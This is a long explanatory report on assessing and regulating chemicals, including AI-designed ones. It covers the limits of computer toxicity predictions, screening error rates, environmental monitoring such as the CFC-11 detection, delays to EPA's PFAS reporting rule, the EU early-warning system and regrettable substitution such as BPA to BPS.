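A predicted harmful dose can be useful even when its range of uncertainty is wide. For harms other than reproductive ones, the median marketed chemical had a predicted harmful dose of 11 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and the bottom of a typical range would be about 0.2. If people took in 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day, their dose would be 200 times lower than even the bottom of that range, and a regulator could reasonably spend its testing money on other chemicals.

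But people's intake of a persistent substance can keep rising. In the earlier example of a substance with a 20-year half-life, the final stock was about 30 times the stock after one year. If intake rose in proportion, the margin of 200 would shrink to about 7.

### The applicability domain

A model's applicability domain is the range of structures similar enough to its training data for users to trust its predictions. One way to measure similarity is to compare the small fragments in each molecule. If one molecule has 40 kinds of fragment, another has 35, and 25 of these are in both, the molecules share 25 of 50 kinds and are 50% similar.

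von Borries and colleagues found that confident predictions were mostly possible for chemicals with an average similarity of at least 50% to their five closest relatives in the training data. Only 34% of the chemicals in their reproductive tests met this standard, and 28% of those in the other tests. Scientists had already studied all of these chemicals in animals. A molecule that AI had designed to be unlike existing ones would be less likely to qualify.

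Most models give an answer for any structure, with no warning when the structure lies outside their domain. The new models give wider ranges for unfamiliar chemicals, which is safer, but the ranges do not always widen enough. In tests on metals and other inorganic compounds that had been left out of training, the errors grew faster than the ranges did.

### Read-across

In read-across, an assessor finds tested substances that are structurally very similar to a new one, explains why the differences in structure should not matter, and uses the test results to infer the new substance's properties. One good study of a very similar substance may be enough, whereas a model needs hundreds of examples. Other scientists can also check the assessor's reasoning. REACH allows read-across in place of some tests.

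Read-across works well when the whole chemical family shares the feature that causes harm. In *Avoiding tomorrow's chemical mistakes today*, Guinée and Vijver (2025) give the example of GenX, a common replacement for PFOA that proved similarly toxic and more mobile in the environment. An assessor who read across from PFOA would have expected the toxicity.

Read-across fails when a small change in structure makes a large difference to toxicity. Von Borries and colleagues predict that the dioxin TCDD, which has four chlorine atoms, becomes harmful at about 0.00001 milligrams per kilogram a day. For the same molecule without the chlorine, they predict about 9 milligrams, roughly a million times as much. An assessor who judged TCDD by its chlorine-free relative would greatly underestimate its toxicity.

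### What computers predict well and badly

Models are most useful for acute toxicity, meaning poisoning soon after a single dose or short exposure, because the tests are quick and laboratories have done many of them. *Two-Stage Machine Learning-Based Approach to Predict Points of Departure* (2024) describes a model of long-term toxicity whose most influential input is a predicted lethal dose, a measure of acute toxicity. The model's developers applied it to more than 30,000 chemicals that are likely to be in the environment and lacked animal data, and found several hundred of high concern.

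Computer prediction is a quick way to choose which chemicals to test first. But it could easily miss a drug like DES, which did not poison the mothers who took it but caused cancer in some of their daughters.

Breakdown is harder to predict. Models can often predict whether a substance will pass the 28-day biodegradation test, because laboratories have run it on many chemicals. But there are far fewer measurements of half-life in soil or sediment, which also depends on temperature, oxygen and the local microbes.

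Existing measurements may not be comparable. Mannan and colleagues found that researchers report biodegradability as lost weight, lost strength, carbon converted to gas or visible disintegration. A plastic that had crumbled into invisible fragments would pass the disintegration test even if microbes had digested none of it. Chalmers' *Closing the data gaps* (2025) describes a Swedish project to predict toxicity, persistence and bioaccumulation by 2029. It acknowledges that current models are not accurate enough to replace experiments on a large scale.

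Four kinds of problem are harder still.

- **Long-term ecological effects.** Few laboratories have followed whole populations of wild animals for years, so models have little to learn from. The models of von Borries and colleagues cover only people.
- **Transformation products.** A model must first predict what will form and then how toxic it will be. If it got the first step right 70% of the time and the second 80%, it would get both right only 56% of the time. For 6PPD-quinone, the second step would also have needed data on coho salmon.
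- **Mixtures.** There are about 50 million ways to pair 10,000 chemicals. Guinée and Vijver write that nobody can yet fully predict the combined effects, so assessors use an extra safety margin instead.
- **Inorganic materials.** The usual ways of describing molecules were designed for drugs, which rarely contain metals.

The Dutch public health institute RIVM (2024) discussed a review of 26 studies that used AI to predict the harm nanomaterials do to aquatic life. Most of the studies covered only metal and metal-oxide particles, and almost none covered carbon nanotubes or graphene. The models also worked only for single-component particles, while developers of advanced materials often combine several components.

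This gap is serious because many of AI's best-known discoveries are crystals that contain metals, and swapping even one element can change a crystal's toxicity.

### The most uncertain chemicals on the market

von Borries and colleagues applied their models to 126,060 marketed chemicals. They made provisional predictions for another 8,054 that were mostly metals, other inorganic compounds and similar substances. The table compares the width of the 95% ranges. The figure for metals comes from tests on chemicals with known results.

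| Group | Top of the range divided by the bottom |
|---|---|
| The 126,060 chemicals, reproductive harm | about 400 |
| The 126,060 chemicals, other harm | about 1,300 |
| Alkyl fluorides, including many PFAS, reproductive harm | about 1,600 |
| Metals and other inorganic compounds, other harm | about 5,000 |
| PCBs, dioxins and many steroids, other harm | more than 1 million |

The 444 alkyl fluorides ranked among the most toxic groups for reproduction, but the training data had results for only nine of them, and for only seven of the 96 dioxins. The models were generally least certain about the most toxic chemicals, because these were rare in the training data. Only 0.4% of the training chemicals harmed reproduction at doses below 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day.

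PFAS and PCBs are among the best-studied persistent pollutants. If predictions are this uncertain for them, they are unlikely to be better for a new family of persistent chemicals with no test results. The study also left out molecules heavier than about 1,000 hydrogen atoms, including most polymers.

### How toxic are molecules designed by AI?

*MolSafeEval* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the output of 28 AI systems that generate molecules. The researchers first built a knowledge graph, a database that links each of 83,925 molecules to its structural features and known dangers. About half of these molecules are chemicals that the European Chemicals Agency lists as hazardous. New molecules are judged by a form of automated read-across, in which software finds the most similar molecules in the graph and a general-purpose language model estimates the danger from their records.

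The team tested the method on molecules with known toxicity. They divided the molecules by framework, meaning the core of rings and links to which other atoms attach, so that no framework in a test also appeared in the graph. This is harder than an ordinary test, where the method may be able to infer a molecule's toxicity from its close relatives. The best version was right for 74% to 85% of molecules, depending on the type of toxicity. It did worst on kidney damage, for which there were data on 504 molecules, and best on lung and airway damage, for which there were data on 3,894.

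Without the graph, the same language model scored only 56% to 69%. The data on known chemicals therefore made a large difference, and the model's general knowledge of chemistry did not make up for their absence.

Depending on the generator, the method classified 48% to 94% of the generated molecules as damaging to the lungs and 8% to 60% as carcinogenic. These are model predictions, mostly for drug-like molecules that nobody has made, and they probably overstate the danger. If the method were right for 85% of toxic molecules and 85% of harmless ones, it would flag at most 85% of any large group, even if every molecule in it were toxic. The 94% figure therefore suggests that the method is biased towards predicting toxicity, at least for lung damage.

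The comparison between generators is more informative, since the same method was used to assess them all. It suggests that the choice of generator and training data can greatly change how many dangerous candidates chemists have to reject. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that because the method relies on resemblance to known hazards, it may miss toxicity that works in an entirely new way.

### Screening 10,000 candidates

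Suppose a company uses a model to screen 10,000 candidates, 200 (2%) of which are harmful. The model flags 80% of the harmful substances (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of the safe ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Safe | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| Total | 2,120 | 7,880 | 10,000 |

The screening reduces the share of harmful substances from 2% among all candidates to 0.5% among those it clears. Laboratories could then test the 2,120 flagged candidates for about a fifth of the cost of testing every candidate. But only one in 13 of the flagged candidates is harmful, so banning everything the model flagged would reject 1,960 safe substances to stop 160 harmful ones.

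The number of false negatives is the number of candidates times the share that is harmful times the share of harmful candidates that the model misses. If both shares stay the same, false negatives rise in proportion to the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Harmful ones missed | False alarms | Sensitivity needed to keep misses at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 1,960 | 80% |
| 20,000 | 80 | 3,920 | 90% |
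| 100,000 | 400 | 19,600 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 196,000 | 99.8% |

A company could raise sensitivity by flagging substances at a lower level of suspicion, but this would create more false alarms. Most missed candidates would never reach the market. Under the same assumptions, about eight of the 404 submissions that EPA received in fiscal 2025 would be for harmful substances, and screening would miss one or two of them. With ten times as many submissions, it would miss about 16 a year.

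### When the errors come together

These figures are averages. If the model's errors were independent, it would nearly always miss between 29 and 51 of the 200 harmful candidates. But suppose all 200 belong to one new chemical family, and the model has an 80% chance of flagging them all and a 20% chance of missing them all. It would still miss 40 on average.

That outcome is worse than the average suggests. Related substances often have similar uses, so they may end up in the same rivers and add to each other's effects. By the time a regulator discovered the danger through one substance, companies might already have built products around the other 199.

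A second model would help most if its errors were independent of the first's. The company could then flag every candidate that either model suspected and miss only 8 harmful ones, though false alarms would rise from 1,960 to 3,528. In practice, different models often learn from the same studies. Von Borries and colleagues found that models using different methods and descriptions of molecules gave highly correlated estimates. This was partly because the models were often right about the same chemicals, but they also had the same gaps in their data. A laboratory test on one or two members of a new chemical family would be a better check than a third model.

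### Designing for safety from the start

Companies can use predictions to screen molecules before making them. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the million candidates for the paint additive were durable enough, and 10 of those would break down quickly in a river. If chemists screened the 1,000 with a model that correctly classified 80% of the biodegradable molecules and 80% of the persistent ones, it would pass 8 of the 10 biodegradable molecules and 198 of the 990 persistent ones. Only about one in 26 of the molecules it passed would be biodegradable.

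The model would still be useful, because chemists would have to test about 26 molecules instead of 100 to find a good one. But a company that trusted the prediction without testing would probably end up selling a persistent additive.

Xu and colleagues found some evidence that safety may not require giving up much performance. Molecules from the same generator had similar values for the desired properties whether or not the method classified them as toxic. However, the generators did not balance the two well. MolGen improved the desired properties most but produced more molecules that looked likely to cause cancer, while MIMOSA did the reverse.

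For materials, the January 2026 plan by Mannan and colleagues to build life cycle assessment into AI-led discovery has five parts:

1. Software extracts data on materials and their environmental effects from published work.
2. Shared databases link the properties of materials to those effects.
3. Models connect the arrangement of atoms to effects at the scale of factories and supply chains.
4. Several models predict how a factory might make the material, and how uncertain that is.
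5. The search looks for materials that perform well and do less damage, taking the uncertainty into account.

The largest obstacle is that databases hold millions of computed crystal structures but describe only thousands of industrial processes, mostly mature ones. For a material that exists only in a computer, assessors must take figures from a similar product or calculate them from engineering principles. Such estimates may be good enough to compare the energy use of two kinds of glass, but they are a poor guide to whether an additive will harm fish in thirty years. A life cycle assessment also needs a toxicity figure, which often comes from the same kind of model.

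The EU's version of this idea is the "safe and sustainable by design" framework, which the European Commission published in 2022. Designers who follow it check a chemical's hazards, its risks in use and its effects over its whole life before it reaches the market. The framework is voluntary, so the paint company would not have to use it.

Guinée and Vijver support the framework but argue that new methods are pointless without better data. They would first screen all chemicals, new and old, for toxicity and persistence. Companies would then supply a minimum set of data on the rest, while governments interpreted the data and monitored the environment. AI would fill the remaining gaps only after these steps, when it could be trained on better data.

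Regulators can use AI before then. A prediction with a realistic uncertainty range can show where a test would be most informative, for example on a few more of the 435 alkyl fluorides that were missing from the training data. The danger that Guinée and Vijver describe arises when predictions replace tests.

### Can assessment speed up as much as discovery?

AI could greatly speed up some assessments. One model can rank a company's whole catalogue overnight, and another can search decades of reports for studies of similar chemicals. But training data is harder to get for toxicology than for materials discovery. Researchers teaching a model which crystals are stable can calculate as many examples as their computers allow, while teaching it which substances cause cancer in old age requires data from animals or people who have lived long enough to develop the disease.

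Newer models have not clearly improved on a 2015 system at predicting toxicity. That system, DeepTox, won a contest to predict 12 toxic effects in laboratory tests, mostly on cells. Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery*, ran newer methods on the contest's original 647 test chemicals. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen toxic chemical above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. DeepTox still had the highest score, 0.846. A neural network from 2017 scored 0.844, and GPT-OSS, a general-purpose model from OpenAI with no special training for the task, scored 0.703.

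The comparison covered only eight methods and did not include the strongest AI models of late 2026, which may well do better. But von Borries and colleagues found that making a neural network more complex did not consistently improve its predictions, and they concluded that the data were the limiting factor.

Tests on human cells are the most promising way to get data faster, since robots can run thousands of them. They can show that a chemical blocks an enzyme or mimics a hormone. Scientists then have to work out whether that effect would make a person or animal ill, at what dose and after how long. Cell tests could have revealed that DES acts like oestrogen, but scientists could not have predicted from that alone that it would cause a rare cancer in the next generation.

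Regulators could also collect more long-term data. If companies had supplied good long-term studies of all 404 substances submitted to EPA in fiscal 2025, the reproductive toxicity training set would have grown by 17% in one year. Each new substance is another structure to predict, but it adds training data only if it comes with such a study.

### Replacing animal tests

Governments in North America and Europe want to use fewer animals in testing, which makes the accuracy of the alternatives more important. In January 2026, *Recommitment to Reducing Animal Testing and Eliminating Mammalian Testing by 2035* (Zeldin, 2026) restored a goal that EPA had set in 2019 and later dropped. The memo counts computer models and cell tests as alternatives. It reports that EPA spared about 1,600 mice and rats in 2025 by using alternatives to assess whether two phthalates, chemicals that soften plastics,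 cause cancer.

Borst (2026) reports in *Zeldin revives push to phase out animal testing* that EPA added more than two dozen methods to its approved list in June, the first update in five years. Chemical companies and animal welfare groups support the goal of phasing out animal testing by 2035, but some scientists doubt that the alternatives will be good enough. By contrast, the House draft of the TSCA amendments gave low weight to computer models.

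The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) sets no final date for the phase-out. It requires alternatives to protect people and the environment as well as current methods do. Non-animal tests for skin allergies have met that standard because scientists understand well how the allergies develop. The Commission describes the effects of repeated doses and harm to reproduction as much harder to assess without animals.

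Long-term studies are the animal tests most likely to reveal delayed harm. Replacing a rabbit skin test with a cell test loses little, and may even predict human reactions better. But if regulators ended long-term studies before they had a proven replacement, they would lose their main evidence of slow damage before a chemical is sold. Developers would also stop getting new examples of such damage to train models on, just as AI was producing more unfamiliar structures.

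There are good scientific reasons to want better tests, apart from the suffering that animal tests cause. Zeldin notes that some animal results may have little relevance to people and that other laboratories cannot always reproduce them, which is consistent with the hundredfold uncertainty in the training data. EPA could keep the long animal studies for persistent substances and unfamiliar chemical families, and use alternatives first for short-term effects and close relatives of known chemicals. The 2035 goal covers only mammals, so EPA could still require tests on fish and birds after that date.

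## Watching for harm after release

Tests and predictions will miss some harmful substances, so regulators also depend on monitoring after release. Somebody has to decide what to look for, take samples, measure what is in them, identify each substance, link it to an effect and alert an authority that can act. Monitoring most often fails at the first step, because nobody looks for most substances, and at identification, because chemists cannot tell which substances produce most of the signals they detect.

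### Deciding what to look for

*How Many Chemicals in Commerce Have Been Analyzed in Environmental Media?* (Muir, Getzinger and colleagues, 2023) searched papers published from 1978 to 2018 and counted 19,776 substances that scientists had tried to measure in the environment. That is less than 6% of the roughly 350,000 chemicals and mixtures in the world's inventories.

The total of 350,000 is uncertain. Bond questions it in *How Do We Calculate the Number of Chemicals in Use*, an article on a chemical industry association's website, and notes that earlier estimates ranged from 25,000 to more than 140,000. But Muir and colleagues also compared their list with three official inventories, leaving out medicines and pesticides. They found measurements for 5.1% of the substances in the US inventory, 7.5% in China's and 9.4% in the EU's. Even these figures are generous, because they include substances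 that laboratories looked for but did not find.

Scientists keep studying the same substances. The 100 most studied, led by metals such as lead and cadmium, accounted for 34% of reports. Laboratories already have methods for these substances, and regulators ask for the results. Coria and colleagues point out that neither companies nor academics are drawn to study a substance with little commercial value and little expected harm.

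According to Bowles, officials choose chemicals to monitor mostly by looking for traits that caused problems before. Premarket tests mostly look for such traits too, so both checks can miss the same substance.

Sampling can fail even for a substance on the list. If a chemical from tyres peaks in a stream for six hours during each of ten storms a year, the peaks total 60 hours. A technician who takes one sample a month at random times has about an 8% chance of catching a peak in that year. Samplers that switch on when it rains, or that soak up chemicals for weeks, do much better.

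### Why chemists cannot name most signals

In targeted measurement, a laboratory looks for substances it already knows. It buys a pure sample of each, called a reference standard, to learn how its instruments respond. It can then measure tiny amounts accurately within days or weeks. In 1974, chemists in the Netherlands and the United States independently found chloroform and related compounds in chlorinated drinking water. EPA measured them in the water of 80 cities and set a legal limit in 1979, according to EPA records and *Advancing the Discovery of Emerging Contaminants* (Qiu, Gago-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026).

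Non-target screening, which helped to find the tyre chemical that kills coho salmon, analyses a sample without a preset list of chemicals to look for. A mass spectrometer gives the molecules in the sample an electric charge, weighs them precisely and breaks them into fragments. The weight usually narrows down the formula, but many molecules can share a formula. For example, C₂H₆O can be ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, or dimethyl ether, a gas.

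The pattern of fragments, called a spectrum, helps chemists tell such molecules apart. To identify a substance, a chemist needs a reference spectrum of it, or at least a proposed structure whose fragments can be compared with the signal. *Curation of Mass Spectrometry Reference Data for Improved Identification and Dereplication* (2026) describes an intermediate method called suspect screening, in which the chemist compares the signals with a list of structures already known from the literature.

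Chemists grade their confidence in a compound's identity on a five-level scale, which *Integrated Chemical and Toxicity Screening of Tap Drinking Water across Western Oregon* (2026) applies to tap water. At level 5 they know little more than the compound's mass, and at level 4 they know its formula. At level 3 they have a possible structure, and at level 2 a probable one. To reach level 1, they must run a reference standard through the same instrument and get the same result.

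Few signals get that far. For *Silicone-Foam Passive Air Samplers for Combined Target and Nontarget Chemical Profiling* (2026), researchers screened chemicals from the air.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Signals detected | 9,189 |
| First matches in spectral libraries | 138 |
| Probable structures after checking | 67 |
| Reference standards obtained | 23 |
| Identities confirmed | 21 |

The team confirmed 21 of the 23 substances it could check, so its careful library matches were reliable. The main problem was that the libraries had no match for about 98% of the signals. The share of substances without a match may be smaller, since one substance can produce several signals. But some signals probably came from transformation products that nobody has made in a laboratory, which no library can contain. Qiu and colleagues report that at best a few percent of the signals in such studies reach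 level 1.

A new AI-designed molecule would have the same problem unless its maker published a spectrum or supplied a standard. Muir and colleagues suggest requiring manufacturers to make standards available, so that scientists could spend their time monitoring instead of rediscovering products that companies already sell.

Screening can still give a quick warning when a signal suddenly grows. A station on the Rhine near Basel screens the river every day. In 2014 it detected ten large spills of compounds that nobody had been monitoring, more than 25 tonnes in total. Chemists could trace a spill upstream and warn waterworks downstream. A slow rise from thousands of small sources would be much harder to notice.

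### Stored samples, blood and wildlife

Stored samples let scientists look for a substance years after it was released. In the late 1990s, Swedish researchers tested breast milk that a Stockholm laboratory had been freezing since 1972. Levels of PBDEs, a group of flame retardants, had risen almost sixtyfold by 1997, doubling every four to five years. The EU banned two of the main PBDE products from 2004. Around 2000, scientists also discovered PFOS in stored samples from marine mammals, some of which had been kept for most of a decade.

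An archive is especially valuable when instruments improve. If the level of a substance doubles every five years, an instrument ten times as sensitive can detect it in samples about 17 years older. Laboratories can also keep the full data from non-target screening and search them again when somebody identifies a new spectrum. But Aurich (2024), in *Revealing chemical trends*, warns that suitable old samples often don't exist, and that past programmes measured only a few dozen chemicals.

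Blood and urine surveys measure what people have absorbed from all sources. Persistent substances can stay in blood for years, while many others leave in urine within days. In the United States, a national survey found that average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following a fall in the use of leaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been considering looser limits on lead in petrol, but in 1985 it cut the permitted amount by about 90%. Surveys like this cannot by themselves show that a substance causes disease. Establishing that can require studying hundreds of thousands of people.

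Wildlife surveillance can reveal harm before anyone suspects a chemical. After many birds died on British farms in the springs of 1960 and 1961, the government and manufacturers quickly agreed to stop treating spring-sown seed with three insecticides. A slower effect took about 20 years to discover. In 1967 Derek Ratcliffe compared peregrine falcon eggs in collections and found that the shells had been about a fifth thinner since 1947, soon after farmers began using DDT. He could date the change only because hobbyists had kept eggs from earlier decades.

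| Method | What it detects | Speed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted measurement | Exact amounts of known substances | Days to weeks | Chloroform in drinking water |
| Non-target screening | Known and unknown substances, mostly without names | A day for a spill, often years to name an unknown | Ten spills in the Rhine |
| Stored samples | Past trends | Months, once somebody knows what to look for | Flame retardants in breast milk |
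| Blood and urine surveys | What people have absorbed | Usually years | Lead from petrol |
| Wildlife surveillance | Deaths, deformities and falling numbers | Days for mass deaths, decades for slow decline | Eggshells thinned by DDT |

### From a substance to an effect

Naming a chemical does not show whether it does harm, and a sample may contain thousands of chemicals. Scientists can expose cells to the whole sample, measure the response, and calculate how much of it the identified chemicals would cause. If the identified chemicals account for 30% of the response, unknown chemicals or combinations cause the other 70%. Qiu and colleagues call this method "iceberg modeling". The method can also reveal mixtures that are harmful even though each ingredient is below its own harmful level.

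Machine learning can help narrow the search. *Combination of Chromatographic and Machine Learning-Driven Virtual Fractionation* (2026) searched river or seabed mud for chemicals that activate the same cell receptor as dioxins. It used a model to sort the chemical signals in each extract by whether the chemicals producing them were likely to activate the receptor. But of about 3,000 signals in each extract, only 259 to 393 matched a spectral library. A cell test also detects only the effect it was designed for, so this one would not show whether a chemical thinned eggshells.

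Someone then has to report signs of harm to an authority. Bowles quotes a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues that found most international scientific bodies on chemicals had no regular duty to look for new risks and give early warnings. A researcher may publish evidence of a worrying trend, but no official has to read it.

### How scientists caught the CFC-11 emissions

The whole chain worked for CFC-11 in 2018. Manufacturers had used this chemical, one of the two main CFCs, to make insulating foam. Governments reported almost no production after 2006, and the Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Two networks of stations kept measuring CFC-11 in the air, as they had since the late 1970s.

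In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the concentration was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Emissions follow from the earlier equation for a persistent substance, rearranged:

E = kS + dS/dt

Around 2012 the atmosphere held roughly 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11. About 1/52 of it, or 106,000 tonnes, broke down each year, but the total fell by only about 51,000 tonnes a year. New emissions, mostly leaks from old foam and equipment, must have made up the difference of about 55,000 tonnes a year. When the decline slowed, either emissions had risen or the atmosphere was destroying less CFC-11.

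Montzka's team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter. Based on computer models, changes in air circulation might explain up to half of this apparent rise. Old products were unlikely to have started leaking so much faster, so the team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. The concentration of CFC-11 had grown in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern. In Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 also carried other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

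Reporters and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then went to Chinese foam makers. In July 2018 the group reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace the pollution back upwind. They found that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

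China's government inspected foam makers and closed illegal producers. By 2019 global emissions had dropped to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. The warning was published about six years after the rise began, and reversing the rise took roughly one more year. But foam made in those years will keep leaking. Eastern China accounted for only 40% to 60% of the global rise, and scientists could not locate the rest because many regions had no station close enough.

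### Why this is hard to repeat in soil and water

Air mixes within a hemisphere in a month or two and around the world in about a year, so a few dozen stations can track the total amount of a chemical in the atmosphere. But a soil sample covers only one field, and a river sample only one catchment for a few hours.

The scientists also knew what CFC-11 levels to expect, because the chemical has no important natural source, its rate of breakdown is well known, and governments had reported almost no production. Any unexplained rise was therefore suspicious. But for most industrial chemicals, nobody outside the companies knows how much is made, how much escapes or how quickly it breaks down, so even a clear rise in a river may come from legal sales.

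Watching many substances at once also produces many false alarms. Monitoring 1,000 substances at 5,000 sites produces 5 million trends. If each has a 5% chance of looking like a rise when nothing has changed, there would be 250,000 false alarms. Requiring much stronger evidence for each trend would reduce that number, but scientists would take longer to detect slow increases. Combining data from nearby sites or related substances would help.

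Money may be a smaller obstacle. If a laboratory could measure 100 known substances in a sample for €500, testing those sites for all 1,000 substances four times a year would cost €100 million. That is a quarter of the estimated cost of putting every new US submission in 2025 through the EU's top tier of tests. But the €500 price assumes that the laboratory already has a method and a reference standard for each substance.

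Finally, the Montreal Protocol gave governments a rule to enforce. But if scientists find an unregulated chemical in a river, authorities usually have to show that it is dangerous before they can restrict it.

### What medicines have that chemicals lack

Doctors know which patients took a medicine, when and at what dose. They can report suspected side effects to a regulator, which looks for effects that appear unusually often with one drug. If 20 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 2,000 of 1 million reports about all other drugs, the ratio is:

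(20 / 1,000) / (2,000 / 1,000,000) = 10

A ratio of 10 is a reason to investigate, though it may be high only because doctors are giving the drug to sicker patients. Doctors also fail to report most side effects.

Monitoring after release can catch harm quickly when it appears soon after a dose. The United States approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in August 1998. By July 1999 officials had 15 reports of babies with a dangerous bowel blockage and recommended suspending the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies put the risk at about 1 in 10,000, too low for the trials to have detected reliably.

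Delayed harm is harder to find, even with medicines. Doctors began prescribing hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure in about 1959. Almost 60 years later, Danish researchers linked national records of prescriptions and cancers and found that heavy users had about four times the usual risk of one type of skin cancer, and the heaviest users about seven times. They could compare people by total dose because Denmark had recorded each patient's prescriptions since 1995.

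No such record exists for the paint additive. People who eat fish from the lake do not know they have swallowed it, and their doctors cannot look up the dose. Blood tests can partly make up for the missing record for substances that persist in the body, but a short-lived one may be gone decades before the illness appears.

US companies must promptly tell EPA if they learn that a chemical presents a substantial risk. This duty is the nearest equivalent to side-effect reporting, but it relies on companies to disclose what they know. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA's claims that it had withheld information about PFOA for years.

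### Trade secrets and the US PFAS rule

Companies often keep a chemical's identity secret so that competitors cannot copy it. According to the Food Packaging Forum, a 2020 study of chemical inventories found that companies had claimed the identities of up to 50,000 chemicals as confidential, and that up to 70,000 more had ambiguous descriptions. Regulators can often see a confidential structure, but independent chemists cannot add it to the lists of chemicals they screen for. They might find the substance in a river and be unable to trace it to a product.

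Secrecy can encourage companies to invest in new products, including safer ones. Giving standards to a few public laboratories would protect a recipe better than publishing it, but university researchers, who make many of the discoveries, would still lack the standards.

In December 2019, Congress told EPA to collect information from every company that had made or imported PFAS since 2011. Under EPA's 2023 rule, these companies must report each chemical's identity, uses, volumes, byproducts, health and environmental effects, worker exposure and disposal. The rule covers roughly 1,000 PFAS (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). Monitoring laboratories would learn from the reports what to look for and where, but EPA has postponed the rule three times.

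| EPA's decision | Start of reporting |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 12 November 2024 |
| September 2024 | 11 July 2025 |
| May 2025 | 13 April 2026 |
| April 2026 | 31 January 2027 at the latest |

EPA blamed the first two delays mainly on its reporting software. For the third, EPA's *Modification to the Start of the Submission Period* (2026) explains that the agency needed more time to consider comments on proposed changes to the rule. In August 2026, the Senate voted 48 to 50 against a Democratic attempt to undo the third delay. If reporting starts on the last possible date and runs for the planned six months, most companies will finish reporting more than seven and a half years after Congress asked for the data.

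EPA expected compliance with its PFAS reporting rule to cost companies nearly $1 billion (Bergeson, 2026, *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*), or about $1 million for each PFAS. In November 2025 the agency proposed exempting imported articles, byproducts, impurities, research chemicals and PFAS at concentrations of 0.1% or less. An importer of jackets may not know what is in the fabric, so the exemptions would remove some costly and unproductive searches. But they would also leave out of the reporting sources of PFAS that outside scientists have the most trouble finding.

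### The EU's new early-warning system

The EU formally adopted its "One Substance, One Assessment" package on 13 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The package consists of three laws. The one that deals with monitoring, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It brings data from several EU agencies together on one platform and sets these deadlines:

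| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 July 2026 | The Commission lists chemicals that need extra scrutiny |
| 2 January 2027 | The European Environment Agency starts an early-warning system |
| 2 July 2027 | The agency completes its first annual report on warning signs |
| 2 November 2027 | Companies and laboratories begin notifying ECHA of safety studies they plan to submit |
| 2 January 2030 | EU agencies commission a survey of chemicals in people in every member state |

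Authorities have nine months to consider acting on the annual report, and must give reasons if they decide to do nothing. A warning can count even when the data are uncertain. But the authorities do not have to restrict anything, and the first nine-month period may not end until April 2028.

The list for extra scrutiny must include possible risks from "innovative rationally designed materials", a description that fits many AI-designed materials. ECHA will gather information on these materials' properties, uses and presence on the market. It can also commission studies and require a company to supply a free sample, which could give laboratories the reference standard they need to identify a signal.

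ECHA is not allowed to commission studies that are mainly research, though, and the early-warning system relies largely on data that others have already collected, so it cannot warn of pollution in a river that nobody has sampled. The survey of people will cover every member state, but the law requires only one round, which cannot show whether chemical levels are rising. The Commission will decide later whether to propose regular surveys.

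EU authorities will be able to see all the data on the platform, including trade secrets, but the public and independent scientists will not. The duty to notify studies in advance should at least make it harder for a company to hide an unwelcome result from regulators. ECHA will have a record that the study began, which regulators lacked for the early PFAS studies, and can ask what happened to it.

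## Restricting a substance and paying for the damage

Suppose scientists show through monitoring that the paint additive is building up in lakes and harming fish. Authorities must decide whether to restrict only that molecule or its chemical relatives too, and which uses can continue while companies look for replacements. Somebody must also pay for the damage already done. In the past, authorities have mostly restricted one substance at a time, which lets companies switch to close relatives. Most payments have come decades after the harm began.

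### When the replacement is harmful too

Replacing a restricted substance with a similar one that proves harmful is called regrettable substitution. It happens partly because the feature that makes a substance useful can also make it dangerous.

Bisphenol A (BPA) has two phenol groups joined by a short bridge. Each phenol group is a carbon ring with an oxygen and a hydrogen atom attached. The phenol groups link BPA molecules into hard plastic. In till receipts, they make the dye darken when the printer heats the paper. They also help the molecule fit the body's receptor for oestrogen. Bisphenol S (BPS) has a different bridge but the same two phenol groups, so it works in receipts and can act like oestrogen too.

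The EU restricted BPA in receipts from January 2020, and many paper makers switched to BPS. Three years later, the EU identified BPS as a substance of very high concern because it can harm reproduction and disrupt hormones. By then, the European Chemicals Agency had examined 148 bisphenols and concluded that more than 30 needed restriction.

GenX replaced PFOA after eight companies agreed with EPA in 2006 to phase PFOA out by 2015. In 2009 an EPA order let DuPont make GenX if it captured 99% of releases. But DuPont's plant in North Carolina was already discharging GenX as a by-product of another process that the order did not cover. People downstream in Wilmington learned in 2017 that it was in their drinking water. In 2021 EPA set a lower safe daily dose for GenX than it then used for PFOA, though it has since cut the PFOA figure much further.

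Some replacements improve on the original. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, in *The Unintentional Role of Chemical Regulation in Regrettable Substitution*, note that shorter PFAS tend to be less toxic and accumulate less in living things than PFOA and PFOS, but they often work less well, so manufacturers need more of them. If a replacement breaks down twice as fast but companies release twice as much, it eventually builds up to the same level in the environment as the original would have, and the original is still there too.

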